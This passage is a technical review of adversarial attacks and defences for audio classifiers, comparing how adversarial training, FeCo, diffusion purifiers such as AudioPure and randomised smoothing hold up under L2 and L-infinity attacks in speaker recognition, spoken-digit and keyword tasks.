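The figure of 46.6 dB may be a misprint. A much smaller perturbation should normally leave better speech quality, but these recordings scored 3.86, slightly lower than the 3.91 for adversarial training alone. A value of 36.6 dB would fit the other rows better. If 46.6 dB is right, quantisation is the study's clearest case of a defence that helps in one norm and harms in the other.

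Most other transformations made adversarial training worse. With mean smoothing, median smoothing or down-sampling, accuracy under 100-step PGD was between 43% and 44%, about 10 points lower than with no transformation.

FeCo was the exception, improving accuracy both on clean recordings and under both attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its randomness, which gives the network slightly different versions of each training recording, much as random cropping does for images. They argue that FeCo is more random than added noise because attackers had to average over about 275 random draws before the model's accuracy stopped falling, compared with about 50 for added noise.

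The first attack on FeCo, which averaged over only 50 draws, was too weak. On a random sample of 1,000 recordings, Chen and colleagues increased the number of draws to 275 and reduced PGD's step size, and FeCo's accuracy fell to 60.6%. They also tuned the attack on the network without FeCo, whose accuracy fell to 47.0%. The better attacks reduced FeCo's advantage from 32 percentage points to 14. Attacking FeCo also takes more computation, because 100 steps with 275 draws each require 27,500 passes through the network, compared with 100 without FeCo.

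FeCo's 96.0% under CW2 is misleading in a similar way. With κ at only 1, a new random grouping of the frames can easily change the result back to the correct speaker. When Chen and colleagues raised κ to 25, the attack succeeded on nearly every recording, but the SNR was only 15.6 dB, so the perturbation had about a sixth of the speech's L2 norm. The attack on the network without FeCo needed perturbations about a twelfth as large, so FeCo does seem to protect against L2 attacks when the network trains with it.

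An even better attack may exist. The attacker's gradient passes through the average of each group but not through the assignment of frames to groups, which is discrete. An attacker who deliberately moved frames between groups might need a smaller perturbation.

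## Purification and adversarial training in other audio experiments

Chen and colleagues found that feature-level methods often did best against L2 attacks. In an experiment on spoken digits, however, a defence that works on features lost much more accuracy under L2 attacks than one that works on the waveform. Both defences were diffusion purifiers, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

### Adding noise and removing it again

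A diffusion model is a generative network that has learned to remove noise. Developers add Gaussian noise to clean recordings in many small steps and train the network to predict that noise. Starting from pure noise, the trained network can then produce new speech. A purifier uses only the last few steps. It first adds a little noise to the suspect recording $x$:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

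Here $\bar\alpha_n$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps $n$ grows. The network then removes noise for $n$ steps. The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation so that the network restores only the speech. The classifier needs no retraining.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, introduced a purifier of this kind called AudioPure. They tested it on one-second recordings of the digits zero to nine, mostly with a classifier that takes mel spectrograms. The right number of steps depends on the size of the perturbation, as their accuracies under 10-step L-infinity PGD show:

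| L-infinity budget | No purifier | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 89% | 67% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 63% |

Too little noise leaves large perturbations effective, and too much destroys the speech. Wu and colleagues chose three steps for their main tests.

If AudioPure's waveform model uses the noise schedule reported for its spectrogram model, three steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024 to each sample, 12 times the usual L-infinity budget of 0.002. But a perturbation that changes all 16,000 samples by 0.002 has an L2 norm of 0.253, about ten times the noise's standard deviation in the direction of the perturbation. Randomised smoothing with this little noise could certify an L2 radius of at most about 0.09. The smoothing theorem therefore can't explain AudioPure's accuracy at this budget, which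 can only be tested with attacks.

### Purifying the waveform or the spectrogram

Wu and colleagues compared two versions of the defence, one that purifies the waveform before feature extraction and one that purifies the mel spectrogram with a diffusion model designed for images. They also trained a classifier against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.002. The attackers knew about each defence and had a budget of 0.002 in L-infinity or 0.253 in L2.

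| Defence | Clean | L-infinity PGD, 10 steps | L-infinity PGD, 100 steps | L2 PGD, 10 steps | L2 PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform purifier | 97% | 89% | 84% | 89% | 84% |
| Spectrogram purifier | 99% | 92% | 71% | 74% | 49% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 71% | 73% | 65% |
| Median smoothing | 100% | 6% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

The L2 budget is almost exactly $0.002 \times \sqrt{16{,}000}$, so the L2 ball contains the L-infinity ball. True accuracy under L2 therefore can't be higher than under L-infinity for any of these defences.

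The L2 attacker probably used more energy as well. In Chen and colleagues' speaker-recognition tests, 50-step PGD produced perturbations whose L2 norm was about 72% of the maximum that the L-infinity budget allowed. If the same holds for the digits, the L2 attacker's perturbations were about 1.4 times as large in L2 norm as the L-infinity attacker's.

The fall from 71% to 65% is better read as evidence that L-infinity training also protects against L2 attacks on this task, since six points seems a small drop against an attacker with a strictly larger set of perturbations. Wu and colleagues cite it as a sign that adversarial training works less well against attacks it was not trained on. A fairer comparison of the norms would use an L2 budget of around 0.18, and the six-point difference might then disappear.

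The spectrogram purifier's drop from 71% to 49% is harder to dismiss, because the waveform purifier's accuracy didn't fall across the same two budgets. But the spectrogram purifier may tolerate larger perturbations less well in any norm, so the drop doesn't show that purifying features is especially weak against L2 attacks. The waveform purifier also loses little accuracy when perturbations grow moderately within L-infinity, with 89% at a budget of 0.002 and 85% at 0.008 under 10-step PGD. Testing the spectrogram purifier at L-infinity budgets of 0.003 and 0.004 would help to separate the two explanations.

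Wu and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram purifier does worse because a spectrogram contains less information than the waveform. The classifier receives only the spectrogram in both cases, so the extra information can help only the purifier. Another possible reason is that the spectrogram purifier has to remove changes to quiet frames after the logarithm in the mel features has amplified them, while the waveform purifier acts before the logarithm. The two diffusion models also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of purifying the waveform instead of the spectrogram.

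The number of attack steps also affects which purifier does better. Under L-infinity PGD, the spectrogram purifier was three points more accurate than the waveform purifier with 10 steps, but 13 points less accurate with 100. Under L2, the spectrogram purifier's accuracy fell from 54% at 50 steps to 49% at 100, so a longer attack might lower it further.

### A certificate for spoken digits

Wu and colleagues also combined the waveform purifier with randomised smoothing. They added noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ to 100,000 copies of the audio, removed it in a single step and took a vote over the results. The table compares the certified accuracies with those of a smoothed classifier trained on noisy audio. Each L2 radius covers any L-infinity change up to that radius divided by $\sqrt{16{,}000} \approx 126$.

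| L2 radius | L-infinity change covered | With purifier | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 0.0020 | 40% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.0040 | 35% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0.0079 | 21% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 0.0119 | 13% | 3% |

At a radius of 0.25, the certificate covers nearly the whole L-infinity budget of 0.002. Certified accuracy at this radius is 40%, compared with 84% under attack, but the two figures come from different classifiers. The certified classifier adds about 20 times as much noise, again assuming the same schedule, and is only 45% accurate even at a radius of zero. The heavy noise therefore accounts for most of the 44-point gap, while extending the radius to 0.25 accounts for only five points.

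Less noise might give a better certificate at this budget. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a vote of 99.4% would be enough for a radius of 0.25, but Wu and colleagues certified only with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1.0. Their radii may also be too small, because a formula in their appendix treats $\sigma$ as the variance of the noise, which would make the standard deviation 0.71 for $\sigma = 0.5$. If they generated the noise that way but used 0.5 to compute the radii, the true radii are about 1.4 times as large.

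### Adversarial training against L2 attacks

In other audio studies, L-infinity training seems to fail almost completely against L2 attacks. Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise 251 speakers. Joshi and colleagues used 40 speakers and an x-vector system, a neural network that summarises each recording as a single vector. The table compares these results with those for the spoken digits and for AudioNet, the second system in Chen and colleagues' study. All four networks had L-infinity training.

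| System | Clean | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 251 speakers | 92% | 43% (PGD, 0.002) | 9% (CW2, no budget) |
| x-vector, 40 speakers | 97.2% | 90.3% (BIM, 0.001) | 4.4% (CW2, no budget) |
| AudioNet, 251 speakers | 95.7% | 53.8% (PGD, 0.002) | 0% (CW2, no budget) |
| Ten spoken digits | 100% | 71% (PGD, 0.002) | 65% (PGD, 0.253) |

The three large drops all come from CW2. Only the digits experiment, where the drop was small, limited the L2 attacker. Low accuracy under CW2 doesn't show whether training made the attack harder. On AudioNet, training did make it harder, because the attacker needed L2 perturbations nearly nine times as large as before.

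Jati and colleagues suggest that training on L-infinity perturbations probably explains the fall from 43% to 9%. They report an average SNR of about 75 dB for CW2 and about 30 dB for PGD, so the CW2 perturbations were less than a hundredth as large in L2. A perturbation that small could change a sample by more than 0.002 only if much of its energy were in a few samples, so nearly all such perturbations would lie inside the L-infinity ball. If they fooled the trained network on 91% of recordings, its accuracy against the best L-infinity attack would have to be far below 43%.

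Either PGD missed most of the successful perturbations, or the 75 dB SNR applies to the undefended network and the trained one needed larger perturbations. The second explanation seems more likely, but the paper doesn't give a separate SNR for the trained network. Either way, the two accuracies don't measure robustness in the two norms at comparable perturbation sizes.

Joshi and colleagues' network also failed against larger L-infinity perturbations, with accuracy falling from 90.3% at a budget of 0.001 to 19.8% at 0.01. When they trained at a budget of 0.01 instead, accuracy rose to 39.2% against the larger L-infinity attack and 32.5% against CW2, but clean accuracy fell to 70.9%. Accuracy under CW2 probably rose because the attack needed larger perturbations and more often ran out of steps, since it had only ten for each setting of its constant $c$.

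### Noise, generative models and a vocoder

Joshi and colleagues tested four other defences on the x-vector system. One adds Gaussian noise to the waveform and uses a classifier fine-tuned on noisy speech. Two others, Defense-GAN and a variational autoencoder (which compresses and reconstructs its input), rebuild the log-mel features. The fourth, the vocoder, rebuilds the waveform. The attackers knew about every defence and computed gradients in two ways. In "approximate" attacks they used BPDA, and in "exact" attacks they computed the gradient through the defence itself.

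| Defence | Clean | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 | CW2, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.3% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Added noise, σ = 0.2 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Defense-GAN, approximate | 95.9% | 23.6% | 2.8% | 60.9% |
| Autoencoder, approximate | 98.9% | 67.2% | 12.7% | 56.1% |
| Autoencoder, exact | 99.4% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 50.2% |
| Vocoder, approximate | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
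| Vocoder, exact | 97.0% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 37.5% |

The vocoder's results depend much more on whether the attack uses exact or approximate gradients than on the norm. It looked almost perfect against both BIM and CW2 when the gradients were approximate, but exact gradients reduced accuracy to 0.8% under BIM with a budget of 0.01, and to 37.5% under CW2. Running BIM for more steps with approximate gradients did not reveal this weakness, as accuracy was still about 99% after 100 steps.

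Defense-GAN and the autoencoder with exact gradients both scored higher under CW2 than under BIM, as feature-level methods did in speaker recognition. But an attacker with no limit on the size of the perturbation should be able to fool any of these systems, if necessary by turning the recording into another speaker's voice. An accuracy of 50% or 60% under CW2 therefore means that the attack often stopped too early or produced examples that failed when tested again. The autoencoder draws random values each time it processes a recording, and with κ = 0 a different draw can restore the correct answer.

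Comparing a defence's accuracy under bounded and unbounded attacks can exaggerate the effect of the norm. Before fine-tuning, added noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ gave 99.4% accuracy under BIM with a budget of 0.001 and 7.5% under CW2, which is unbounded. But BIM with a budget of 0.01 reduced accuracy to 0%, so the noise also failed against a larger L-infinity perturbation. Joshi and colleagues found that the noise had to be about ten times the L-infinity budget to resist BIM.

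The high accuracies for added noise may also be overestimates. Chen and colleagues criticised the attacks for not properly accounting for the noise's randomness. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) warns that such attacks make a random defence look more accurate than it is. Joshi and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over many noisy copies.

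They also classified a single noisy copy of each recording instead of taking a vote over many copies, so the smoothing certificate doesn't apply to their classifier. Even with a vote, it would cover only the smaller budget, 0.001 per sample. Their recordings last about 3.7 seconds on average, so changes of that size have an L2 norm of at most about 0.25, and the prediction would be guaranteed if 89% of the noisy copies got the same label. Changes of 0.01 can reach an L2 norm of about 2.4, but noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ can certify a radius of at most about 0.8. Without a certificate, the 97.7% accuracy at the larger budget depends entirely on how strong the attack was.

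### Rebuilding speech before transcription

Hussain and colleagues obtained a different ranking in speech recognition. Their WaveGuard detector compares the transcripts of a recording before and after a transformation, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. An adaptive attacker therefore has to make both versions of the recording transcribe to the attacker's chosen sentence.

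They measured detection by AUC (the area under the ROC curve) and counted a defence as broken once its AUC fell to 0.5 (random guessing) or below. The table gives the average peak size of the perturbations at that point, on the scale from −1 to 1. Linear predictive coding models each sample as a weighted sum of earlier ones and rebuilds the speech from the weights.

| Transformation | Peak change when broken |
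|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.0028 |
| Rounding | 0.0066 |
| Down-sampling and up-sampling | 0.0104 |
| Linear predictive coding | 0.066 |
| Rebuilding from the mel spectrogram | 0.075 |

In WaveGuard's tests, rounding, a time-domain method, failed against fairly small L-infinity perturbations, while rebuilding the audio from mel features withstood much larger ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the speaker-recognition pattern, but WaveGuard's attackers knew about the defence, and rounding also became less effective in Chen and colleagues' adaptive tests. WaveGuard had no matching L2 test, so its results can't show whether either method works better against L-infinity perturbations than against L2 ones.

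The vocoder in Joshi and colleagues' experiment also rebuilds speech from a mel spectrogram, yet it failed at a budget of 0.01. The attackers' goals probably explain much of the difference. A speaker-recognition attacker only has to cause one misidentification, whereas the WaveGuard attacker has to produce a particular sentence twice. The WaveGuard attacker also had to approximate the gradient through a different reconstruction method, so a better attack might break WaveGuard with smaller perturbations.

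### Later purifiers and stronger attacks

Researchers have since applied diffusion purifiers to speaker verification, which checks whether a recording matches a claimed identity. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. After 100 attack steps on one system, the rate was 99.0% under an attack labelled L2 and 95.8% under an L-infinity attack. The purifier reduced these to 4.5% and 4.3%, and adding noise alone reduced them to 5.0% and 3.9%.

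The apparently equal protection in both norms is hard to interpret, because the two attacks' budgets may be on different scales or one attack may be mislabelled. The budgets were numerically equal, and an L2 ball lies inside the L-infinity ball of the same radius, so the L2 attack should have been weaker. It was stronger on the undefended system. The attackers also didn't know about the defence, and the purifier had trained on examples from the attack labelled L2.

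The main benefit of the denoising step may be better sound. In the same study, purified recordings scored 3.12 on PESQ, compared with 1.56 for recordings with added noise. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the step more directly in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* by running AudioPure with and without denoising. The error rates were very close under a 50-step L-infinity attack. They therefore trained a network to choose noise that helps the speaker-verification system, and made the denoiser optional. They report that this method works against PGD in both norms and against attackers who know about the defence.

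Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, protect systems that distinguish synthetic speech from real speech. Strong purification can remove the subtle traces that reveal a fake, so they try to leave clean recordings unchanged. They first purify the spectrogram lightly and measure how much the detector's score changes. If the score changes little, they use the original recording. Otherwise, they purify it more strongly. The method performed best overall in a comparison with nine other defences under L2 and L-infinity attacks. It also remained effective against an attacker who knew about it.

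Such results may not hold against stronger attacks, and image researchers have already had to revise their own attacks on purifiers. Computing the exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so early tests of DiffPure, the image purifier on which AudioPure builds, used an approximation called the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) points out that this method depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps to disrupt the reconstruction, and outperforms earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin.

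Researchers later found ways to compute exact gradients without running out of memory. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combines these with PGD and averaging over random draws, and finds that DiffPure and another image purifier are less robust than their designers had reported. *ADBM* (2024) recommends much the same test, with many attack steps and many random draws, and finds that using fewer denoising steps hardly affects robustness with one common sampling method. This fits the finding in speaker verification that the added noise provides most of the protection.

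AudioPure's reported accuracy could fall in the same way, because Wu and colleagues also used the adjoint method. Accuracy barely changed when they tried up to 150 PGD steps and more random draws, but neither check would correct an inaccurate gradient. A better test would compute exact gradients through all of AudioPure's denoising steps, which should take little compute because there are only three. Until someone runs that test, 84% is best read as an upper estimate in both norms.

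### Why the results disagree

The next table shows how the accuracy of several defences changes between L-infinity and L2. The FeCo results are for the version that works on the original features. The CW2 attacks on FeCo and on Chen and colleagues' added noise used κ = 50, which produced perturbations about as large as PGD's. The CW2 attacks on the x-vector system used κ = 0.

| Defence | Attacker knows the defence | L-infinity | L2 | L2 attack |
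|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeCo | No | 12.7% | 42.0% | CW2 |
| Defense-GAN | Yes | 23.6% | 60.9% | CW2 |
| Autoencoder, exact gradients | Yes | 35.3% | 50.2% | CW2 |
| Spectrogram purifier | Yes | 71% | 49% | PGD |
| Added noise, Chen and colleagues' system | No | 76.6% | 78.5% | CW2 |
| Added noise, x-vector system | Yes | 97.8% | 96.9% | CW2 |
| Waveform purifier | Yes | 84% | 84% | PGD |

The first four defences act on features. The three that did better under L2 faced CW2. The spectrogram purifier did worse under L2, where it faced PGD, which doesn't stop at a target confidence and had a larger set of perturbations to choose from than in L-infinity. The type of L2 attack therefore explains the direction of the change better than the fact that these defences act on features. It may not explain all of FeCo's gain, because CW2 at κ = 50 also pushed examples well past the decision boundary.

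The last three defences add noise to the waveform, and their accuracy changed by at most two points, roughly as expected from Gaussian noise at equal energy. The waveform purifier's result is more surprising, because its L2 attacker could use more energy. This result could reflect real robustness to larger perturbations or weak adjoint gradients.

Wu and colleagues also tested AudioPure on four spoken keywords, with a different classifier, a retrained purifier and two denoising steps instead of three. Clean accuracy was 91%, and accuracy under 10-step L-infinity PGD was 61%, compared with 89% for the digits at the same budget. This 28-point difference between the two tasks is larger than any change between norms in the digits experiment.
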